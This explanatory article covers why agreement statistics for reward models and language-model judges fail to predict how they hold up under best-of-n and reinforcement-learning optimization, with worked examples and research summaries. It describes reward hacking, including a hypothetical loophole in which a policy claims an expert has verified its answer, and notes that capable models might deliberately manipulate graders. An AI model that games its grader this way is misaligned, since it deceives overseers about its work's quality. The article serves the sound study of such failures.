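# Why a grader's agreement score fails to predict its worth as an optimization target

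## What does a grader's agreement score measure, and how is a grader optimized against?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, first learn to continue text by training on a vast body of writing. Developers then train them further to follow instructions, answer correctly and write well. This later training requires a score for every answer the model produces. People could not score that many answers by hand, so developers use a grader, which scores them automatically. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, produces answers, the grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

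Developers often choose a grader by its agreement score, which measures how closely the grader's judgments match those of people, or of a stronger grader, on a fixed set of existing answers. During training, however, the policy keeps producing new answers, and the grader's scores influence what those answers look like.

### Kinds of grader

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to output a number instead of text. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built theirs from Llama-3-instruct-8B, an open model from Meta, and trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The main term in the loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. This term shrinks as the preferred answer's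 score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard step in making chat assistants. People compare a limited number of replies, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and it then scores the replies that nobody has time to read.

A language-model judge is a language model that receives a question, an answer and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges that give each answer a whole number from 0 to 9. Arena-Hard, a more familiar public benchmark, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by default to compare a model's replies with a baseline model's, and the model's score is its share of wins.

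A model-based verifier has the narrower job of deciding whether an answer matches a known solution. Suppose the answer key to a mathematics exercise has "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5" or "fifty per cent". A program that compares characters would mark both answers wrong. A verifier, usually a small language model, can recognize that both equal 1/2.

### The agreement statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Reward models produce scores on no fixed scale rather than labels, so researchers usually report pairwise accuracy for them. The test set consists of pairs of answers in which a person or a stronger model has marked the better one, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives that answer the higher score. Random guessing yields 50%. Accuracy depends only on the order within each pair, so scoring the better answer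 0.1 higher counts the same as scoring it 10 higher, and small and large errors also count equally.

Percent agreement is easy to misread when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give an example in which 95% of the utterances in a dialogue are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the utterances, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. Raters who choose at random, with each label equally likely, agree on half the items when there are two labels and on a third when there are three.

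Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two independent raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance.

Suppose a grader and a human reference each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. Both pass 85 and both fail 5. The grader alone passes another 5, and the reference alone passes the remaining 5. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater passes 90 answers, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a further check, computing agreement separately for each label. Agreement is 85 out of 90, or 94%, for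 passes but only 5 out of 10 for fails, so the high overall figure comes almost entirely from answers that both raters passed.

Krippendorff's alpha is instead defined in terms of disagreement, as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates D_e from both raters' pooled labels, whereas kappa uses a separate pass rate for each rater. In the example, the pool holds 180 passes and 20 fails, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 10)/(180 × 20), or about 0.45. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold for such coefficients, and these two raters fall well below it despite agreeing nine times out of ten.

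Alpha also handles several raters, missing scores and numerical scales. On a numerical scale, it weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the scores, so a 9 against an 8 counts 1 and a 9 against a 2 counts 49. This weighting can change the result considerably. In Krippendorff's worked example, alpha is 0.74 when he treats the five values as unordered categories and 0.85 when he treats them as numbers. Liu and colleagues used alpha to compare their 0-to-9 judges with a stronger judge on 738 test examples.

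None of these statistics shows the direction of the disagreements. The table keeps the example's 85 shared passes and 5 shared fails and changes only who passes the 10 disputed answers.

| The 10 disputed answers | Percent agreement | Kappa | Alpha | Answers rejected by the reference that the grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes 5, reference passes 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
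| Grader passes all 10 | 90% | 0.46 | 0.45 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Reference passes all 10 | 90% | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The last column shows the grader's false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that it accepts as good. This rate ranges from zero to two thirds, while the agreement statistics hardly change. Kappa even rises slightly when all the disagreements are in the same direction. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, include this among their objections to kappa, since systematic disagreement between raters should lower a reliability figure. A developer who plans to train against the grader should care most about the lenient case, because a policy can learn to produce bad answers that the grader accepts.

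Hayes and Krippendorff also say that, for any such figure, the items raters label should be a random sample, or nearly one, of the material whose reliability is in question. An agreement score from one collection of answers is therefore evidence about answers of that kind, and a policy in training may soon produce a different kind.

### Reliability and validity

Educational measurement distinguishes between reliability and validity, which an agreement score tends to conflate. Reliability is the consistency of scores across raters, occasions or test questions. A grader that gives the same essay a 7 on Monday and a 4 on Tuesday is unreliable. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. Validity is unlikely without some reliability, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio point out, for example, that two observers may share a prejudice.

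A grader's agreement with people can be evidence of validity as well as consistency, because human judgement is what the grader should capture, and psychologists count a match between a test and an outside criterion as evidence of validity. But Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), denied that a simple correlation with a criterion could settle the matter. He held that validity is a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the questions, the people who answer and the setting, so a conclusion has to be checked again for other people or another setting. With a grader, the policy takes the place of the test-taker, and training changes the policy at every step.

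Messick named two threats to a test's validity, and both apply to graders. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow to capture its construct, the thing it is meant to measure, as when a grader of medical advice responds to tone and structure but not to the dosage. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something extraneous moves the scores, as when a grader favours long answers whatever they contain. Messick described this variance as reliable, which makes it hard to see in an agreement score. A grader that consistently favours length will agree with a reference that also favours it.

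*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) proposes writing out the argument that leads from a score to its use, stating every assumption, and then testing those assumptions. More ambitious claims need more support. Suppose a developer wants a grader to rank a thousand existing answers. The developer needs to assume little more than that the grader makes few serious errors on answers like these, and a good agreement score on a fair sample supports that directly. To use the same grader as a training target, the developer must also assume that its errors will stay few on answers the policy has not yet produced, and that training will not push the policy towards the errors that remain. The agreement score offers hardly any evidence for either assumption. The grader can therefore be valid for ranking but not for training, just as a mathematics test can be fit for placing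 pupils in courses but not for judging their teachers.

Researchers disagree about whether validity should cover how a test score is used. AERA, APA and NCME, three American professional bodies for education research, psychology and educational measurement, jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which defines validity in terms of score interpretations for proposed uses. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends this definition because it treats interpretation and use as a single idea. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that they are incompatible concerns that need different methods. The disagreement matters little for graders, because even on Cizek's view a developer would need separate evidence to defend using a grader in training. That evidence is harder to get than evidence of reliability. Stanford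 AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to its textbook on AI measurement notes that excellent tools exist for quantifying reliability, while validity requires domain expertise and theory that no purely statistical procedure can supply.

### Two ways to optimize against a grader

Optimizing against a grader means selecting outputs, or changing the model that produces them, to raise the grader's scores. Optimization pressure is how strongly this process favors higher scores.

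Best-of-n sampling applies optimization pressure without changing the policy, so it can only choose among answers the policy already produces. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the grader scores each one, and the procedure keeps the answer with the highest score. A larger n applies more pressure and gives rare answers more chances to appear. If the policy produces a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, the chance that at least one appears among n samples is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100. If the grader scores that kind of answer above all others, best-of-n will select one with the same probability.

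Reinforcement learning removes that limit by altering the policy itself. A common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which Liu and colleagues used in their experiments. In each step the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, eight in their case, and the grader scores all of them. The algorithm then turns each score r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

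The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in answers with a negative advantage. A clipping rule keeps each update small. Many implementations add a penalty for differing from the starting policy, though Liu and colleagues left it out by default because they saw no benefit from it. The updated policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats, for up to 1,200 steps in their runs.

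Suppose seven of the eight answers score 5 and one scores 9. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation about 1.32, so the high scorer has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If the high scorer had 5.1 instead of 9, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A tiny difference in score within the group can therefore push the policy as hard as a large one. Such small differences do occur in practice. Liu and colleagues wanted a finer signal than whole numbers provide, so they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, for example, yields 7.4. If all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal for training the policy.

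### Training score and reference score

The training score, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the score from the grader that the policy is optimized against. Because the procedure is designed to raise this score, an increase doesn't by itself show that the answers have improved. To check that, researchers need a reference score, often called the gold reward, from a more trusted measure that plays no part in the optimization. Ideally it would come from careful human judgement, but Wen and colleagues note that the true human reward function is generally inaccessible, and they use another reward model instead. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, whose ratings they had also used to train their smaller judges. Such a substitute makes experiments repeatable and cheap, but it is also a grader and makes errors of its own.

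Overoptimization is the stage at which the training score keeps rising while the reference score stalls or falls. Reward hacking is raising the training score by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better. The two need not occur together. If the grader and the reference share a flaw, a policy can raise both scores by exploiting it, and comparing the scores will not reveal the reward hacking.

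## Why can a grader with high agreement be a poor target?

An agreement score is an average over a fixed set of outputs, each counted equally. Optimizing against the grader makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those it scores too high, so these errors matter more as optimization continues. An error too rare to affect the agreement score can end up determining what the policy produces.

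### Two graders and a loophole

Suppose 60% of a policy's outputs are good and 40% are bad. The bad ones include a rare kind, 0.1% of all outputs, that one of two graders wrongly rates as good. This loophole might be a reply claiming that an expert has already checked the answer.

Grader A passes or fails each output. It makes random mistakes on 10% of ordinary outputs, good and bad alike, but always fails outputs that use the loophole. Grader B judges every ordinary output correctly but scores outputs that use the loophole higher than any good output. A agrees with a perfect reference on about 90% of outputs and B on 99.9%, so a developer choosing by agreement would pick B.

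Best-of-n sampling with A picks at random among the outputs that A passes. A passes nine tenths of the good outputs and a tenth of the ordinary bad ones, which amount to 54% and 4% of all outputs respectively, so the choice is good 93% of the time. Raising n further makes no difference, because A gives every pass the same score. Under B, the choice is good as long as the sample contains a good output and no loophole. For all but the smallest samples, that probability is very close to 0.999ⁿ.

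| n | Good outputs when A selects | Good outputs when B selects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 71 | 93% | 93% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 37% |

B is the better grader until near n = 71, then becomes the worse one, and is much worse under heavy selection, although neither agreement score has changed. A test could also easily miss B's flaw. A random set of 738 outputs, the number of examples on which Liu and colleagues compared their judges, would contain no loophole 48% of the time.

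Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the general pattern. Rank the outputs for a prompt by training score, and let Q(u) be the average reference score at quantile u, where u = 0.99 marks the 99th percentile. The expected reference score under best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ is uniform when n = 1 and concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. A flaw confined to the top fraction δ of the scores can lower V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the reference score, so it has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. B's flaw has δ = 0.001 and lowers V(n) by almost exactly this maximum.

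The same weights show how far best-of-n moves a policy. Researchers usually measure that distance by the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the outputs of the new policy. If no two outputs have the same score, the ratio at quantile u is n uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging its logarithm gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in sampling moves the policy only about four times as far. Wen and colleagues plot overoptimization against the square root of this distance. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, and it overstates the distance when scores tie or single outputs have substantial probability. Grader A is an extreme case because it gives every pass the same score, so it never moves the policy more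 than 0.54 nats, however large n becomes.

Reinforcement learning can make the loophole more frequent. Suppose GRPO uses groups of eight, and B scores ordinary bad outputs 0, good ones 1 and the loophole 2. At first only 0.8% of groups contain a loophole. In a group with one loophole, five good outputs and two ordinary bad ones, the loophole has an advantage of +1.9 and each good output only +0.2. The update therefore raises the loophole's probability much more strongly, and later groups contain it more often. Once loopholes outnumber ordinary bad outputs in a group, the mean score rises above 1 and the good outputs have a negative advantage, so training makes them less likely.

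How soon this happens depends on how often the starting policy produces the loophole and how often the grader accepts it. The product of these two rates is the policy's exposure, which a developer can try to measure before training.

A's safety also depends on its mistakes being random. If A always passed bad answers written in a certain style, the policy could learn that style. Training would not favour those answers over good ones, because A would score them no higher, but it would not discourage them either.

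### Noise that selection can tolerate

Some imperfect graders have no loophole. Suppose that the training and reference scores, measured in standard deviations from their means, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r over the starting policy's outputs. An output with training score s has an expected reference score of r·s. The expected reference score of the best-of-n output is therefore r times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. That maximum is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000.

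Pairwise agreement depends on r as well. For two random outputs, the difference in training score and the difference in reference score are also jointly normal with correlation r, and they have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation r | Pairwise agreement | Reference score at n = 10 | At n = 100 | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
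| 0.7 | 75% | 1.08 | 1.76 | 2.27 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 1.38 | 2.26 | 2.92 |

In this model, a developer needs to know only a grader's agreement. The grader with higher agreement is better at every n, and more selection always helps, even when the grader orders only 60% of pairs correctly.

The training score exaggerates the gain. Wen and colleagues treat the grader's score as the reference score plus independent normal noise, which implies that a fraction r² of any rise in the training score is real. At 75% agreement, r² is about one half, so about half of the apparent improvement is noise. They found outliers when they compared this prediction with their own reward models. With one model as the reference, the reference score hardly fell under heavy selection, but with another it fell for almost every grader they tried, including graders of similar accuracy. Normal noise alone cannot explain these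 results.

### Heavy tails and uneven errors

A very high score is better evidence of quality when very large errors are rare. An output that scores far above the rest may be excellent, have benefited from a large error, or both. With normally distributed errors, extreme values are so improbable that the likeliest explanation is a moderate amount of each, so a high score is still evidence of quality. But if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, one enormous error is a likelier explanation than a combination of quality and moderate luck.

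*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the training score as U = V + X, where V is the reference score and X is the error, and keeps only outputs with U above a threshold t. It proves that if V and X are independent, X is subexponential (a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed), and V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, then the average V of the remaining outputs returns to the average over all outputs as t rises, so extreme selection achieves nothing. If X is independent of V and its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average V instead grows without limit.

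*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the training score and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Past some point, a higher score is therefore evidence of a worse output.

Heavy tails also weaken the penalty for differing from the starting policy, which is usually proportional to the KL divergence. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produced such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average training score by about 1.5 while diverging by only 0.013 nats. If it instead produced outputs scoring above a million, one time in a million, the gain would be the same and the divergence about 0.00003 nats. With normally distributed scores, reaching 1,000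 standard deviations one time in a thousand would require a divergence of about 500 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that, when training scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average training score at an arbitrarily small divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the errors, that policy's reference score may be no better than the starting policy's.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow. The problem cannot arise if the grader's scores stay within fixed limits. Best-of-n is less vulnerable because it cannot raise the probability of a rare output by an arbitrary amount. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the expected training score under best-of-n grows no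 faster than a power of log n for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences whose Starling scores were too high. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

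*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the reference score falls under strong optimization, which should not happen if the grader's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. In their example, the grader is unbiased at every quality level, but its scores are noisy for middling outputs and exact for the rest. Almost all of the very highest scores then go to middling outputs, because only noise can produce scores that high.

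Noise does even more damage when it is greatest on bad outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed noise, best-of-n converges on the quality level where the noise is greatest as n grows. If that level is below average, a large enough n gives worse results than picking at random. In their simulations, with n up to 512, selection became harmful in four of six such settings. In one of those four, the grader still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

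*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for where the turn comes when answers are simply correct or wrong. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one at about

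n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

If a grader's scores average 1 point higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, it orders 73% of correct–wrong pairs properly and n* is about 3,000. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.5 lowers the share of properly ordered pairs only to 71%, but reduces n* to about 7, so the grader fails within ten samples rather than after thousands.

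In these models, better agreement still allows more optimization, but it doesn't remove the limit. Gui and colleagues simulated independent errors with heavy tails. With the heaviest tails, best-of-n performance eventually fell at every correlation they tried, but a higher correlation delayed the decline and made it milder.

Their evidence from real graders is also more reassuring than the theory. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 candidate answers for each prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their own measure, which looks only at the top scores, at identifying the cases where limiting n would help. However, with 32 candidates, a flaw as rare as the loophole would appear for about 3% of prompts, so the test could provide little evidence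 about it.

### A low average error does not bound the loss

The point holds without special distributions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that the training and reference scores stay within a fixed range and that the grader has mean squared error ε² on outputs from the starting policy. This error measures agreement under ideal conditions, since it uses the right prompts and the policy's own outputs. The paper studies regret, the amount by which the expected reference score falls short of that of a good comparison policy.

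For best-of-n, they prove that regret is at most of the order of

C·log(1/ε)/n + √(n ε²)

Here C measures how rare the comparison policy's outputs are under the starting policy, and scores are scaled to a range of 1. The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good output. The second grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If all the error is on outputs whose probability rises n-fold, the mean squared error rises from ε² to nε², and the typical error from ε to √n·ε.

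Huang and colleagues also prove that the growing term reflects losses that can actually occur. For any ε up to 1/4 and any sufficiently large n, some combination of policy, grader and reference has regret at least of the order of √(nε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. An average error above zero, however small, therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss at every n. This is a worst-case result, and many graders with the same ε² will do much better.

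If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, and B scores the loophole just above a good output, the mean squared error is about 0.1 for A and 0.001 for B. By this measure, A looks a hundred times worse. For B, the bound √(nε²) is 0.1 at n = 10 and 1 at n = 1,000, while the actual losses are 0.01 and 0.63. For A, the bound is already 1 at n = 10, so it guarantees nothing, yet A's loss never exceeds 0.07 once n is at least 10. The mean squared error doesn't show whether the errors are on outputs that optimization will select.

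Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit like n. The corresponding bound replaces n with the average factor by which training raised the probability of the new policy's outputs. A policy that produced only B's loophole would have a factor of 1,000. The bound would then be √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, which is exactly what that policy loses.

Part of the loss comes from the selection method. When Huang and colleagues applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an open reward model, accuracy first rose and then fell as n grew. They designed an alternative that penalizes large departures from the starting policy, and proved that extra samples cannot push its performance below a guaranteed level. They also proved that no method of this kind can fully escape the grader's errors, because worst-case regret is always at least a quarter of √(C·ε²).

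### The forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data is liable to break down once someone tries to use it for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to almost any measure that fails once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures.

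Regressional Goodhart occurs when a score contains normal noise. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. Every imperfect measure has this problem, which on its own makes optimization less effective but not harmful.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The grader may have learned a simplification that works only for ordinary outputs. For example, a reward model trained on short answers might learn that more detail is always better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as it does at the top of Grader B's scale.

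Causal Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated but raising one does not raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to reward length. Selecting answers by their score then yields longer answers that are no more informative. In Manheim and Garrabrant's school example, pupils' scores on two tests are correlated partly because only some pupils have general test-taking skills. Once a teacher has trained all the pupils in those skills, the correlation is likely to weaken.

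Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* assumed that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could. But a policy can produce a similar effect without intentions, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, including features that never varied in the outputs the developer used to measure agreement.

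These mechanisms often occur together, and an agreement score is informative mainly about the regressional one. If the noise is normal, the score determines r, which in turn determines the whole effect of selection. The other three mechanisms depend on outputs that may be rare in a fixed test set, or on what happens when someone deliberately changes the outputs.

### Accurate graders that teach slowly

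A grader can also be a poor target without rewarding anything bad. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but reinforcement learning depends on those distances.

Suppose a policy produces three answers equally often, with reference scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. One grader scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and orders every pair correctly. Another scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, and gets one of the three pairs wrong. In basic policy-gradient training, the push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. The first update therefore raises the average reference score 35 times as fast under the less accurate grader. That grader is the better target only for a limited period, because if training continues long enough, it will lead the policy to the middle answer, while the accurate grader will lead it to the best one.

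In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalize this observation using reward variance, the variance of the grader's scores over the answers the policy gives to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reference score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, because a small variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly.

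A second theorem by Razin and colleagues shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate grader under which improvement takes arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it is fast. The accurate grader gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate one scores a single good answer much higher than the rest, which it ranks wrongly. The proof assumes exact gradients, very small steps, and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible output.

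They then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the reference and trained five more reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models. They also compressed the reference's scores while preserving their order, producing a perfectly accurate grader with low variance. Razin and colleagues put all scores on a common scale, and the table shows three of the five trained models and both versions of the reference.

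| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs only | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Reference, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Reference itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reference raised the true reference score much more slowly than less accurate graders did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the trained models worked better than the uncompressed reference. After one epoch, the gain in reference score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because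 the compressed reference, which is perfectly accurate, was deliberately included, and with so few graders none of these correlations is precise. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, as the reference score levelled off sooner under the imperfect graders and could begin to fall.

This weakness depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so compressing them has no effect, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate grader is always optimal for this method. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels any uniform shrinking. The theorems concern training without this division, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions carry over to GRPO in practice.

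A grader can also slow training even when it ranks the best answer first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a bad answer that the grader scores above the policy's current average but below the best answer. Training first moves the policy towards the bad answer and may stall there, delaying progress towards the best one.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A grader may clearly separate one model's answers but give nearly equal scores to all of another's. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models against four public reward models, which scored from 65 to 91 on the benchmark RewardBench. Which reward model produced the largest gain in reference score depended on the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and raised its own training score the most, but it was too inaccurate to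 produce a matching gain in the reference score. A benchmark that gives each reward model one score for all policies cannot reflect these differences.

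## Does benchmark accuracy predict what a reward model produces in training?

In theory, an accurate reward model can be a poor optimization target. To find out how often this happens in practice, researchers optimize a policy against each of several reward models and check whether the most accurate ones yield the best policies. The first results supported using accuracy as a guide, but later results were much more mixed.

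### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how the reference score changes as optimization continues. Their reference was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs written by the policy. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on nine tenths of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model, using best-of-n and PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO is an older method related to GRPO that compares an answer's score with a second network's prediction instead of a group average.

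If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the reference score closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α mainly reflects how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β, and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Halving β therefore doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

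Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could improve for longer before declining. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, so almost all of the benefit of a larger reward model came from β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

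Gao and his co-authors also suspected that two reward models with equal loss on the held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, even if they differed in size and training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If this were true in general, developers could safely choose reward models by their agreement on held-out data. But the experiment's conditions favored agreement as a predictor. All the reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same perfectly consistent labels, and the test pairs came from the policy itself. They warn that their synthetic results might not carry over to human preferences, partly because reward models tend to resemble one another.

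### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen and colleagues varied the quality of the labels instead. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 pairs of answers, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model served in turn as the reference for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark with about 3,000 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. They measured the outcome as a ratio:

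(gain in reference score from optimizing against the reward model) / (gain from optimizing against the reference itself)

Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-n (n = 1,280) and 0.64 under PPO, so it accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation in outcomes, respectively. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, and reward models of similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. The most accurate reward model also did not reliably produce the best policy. The average of 1/rank for its policy was 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO, where 1 would mean the policy always ranked first and 0.5 could mean it always ranked second.

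These figures depend on how the reward models differ and how training is set up. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the share of reversed labels, the correlation under best-of-n was much lower, possibly because the reward models were too similar in accuracy. They also varied the penalty that keeps PPO close to the starting policy. The rank correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a moderate one and 0.63 with a larger one.

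The choice of test answers also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Replacing RewardBench's original answers with the policy's own lowered the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-n and raised it only slightly under PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65. The quality of the answers made more difference than their source. The most predictive tests paired a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, so that the reward model increasingly has to distinguish good answers from better ones.

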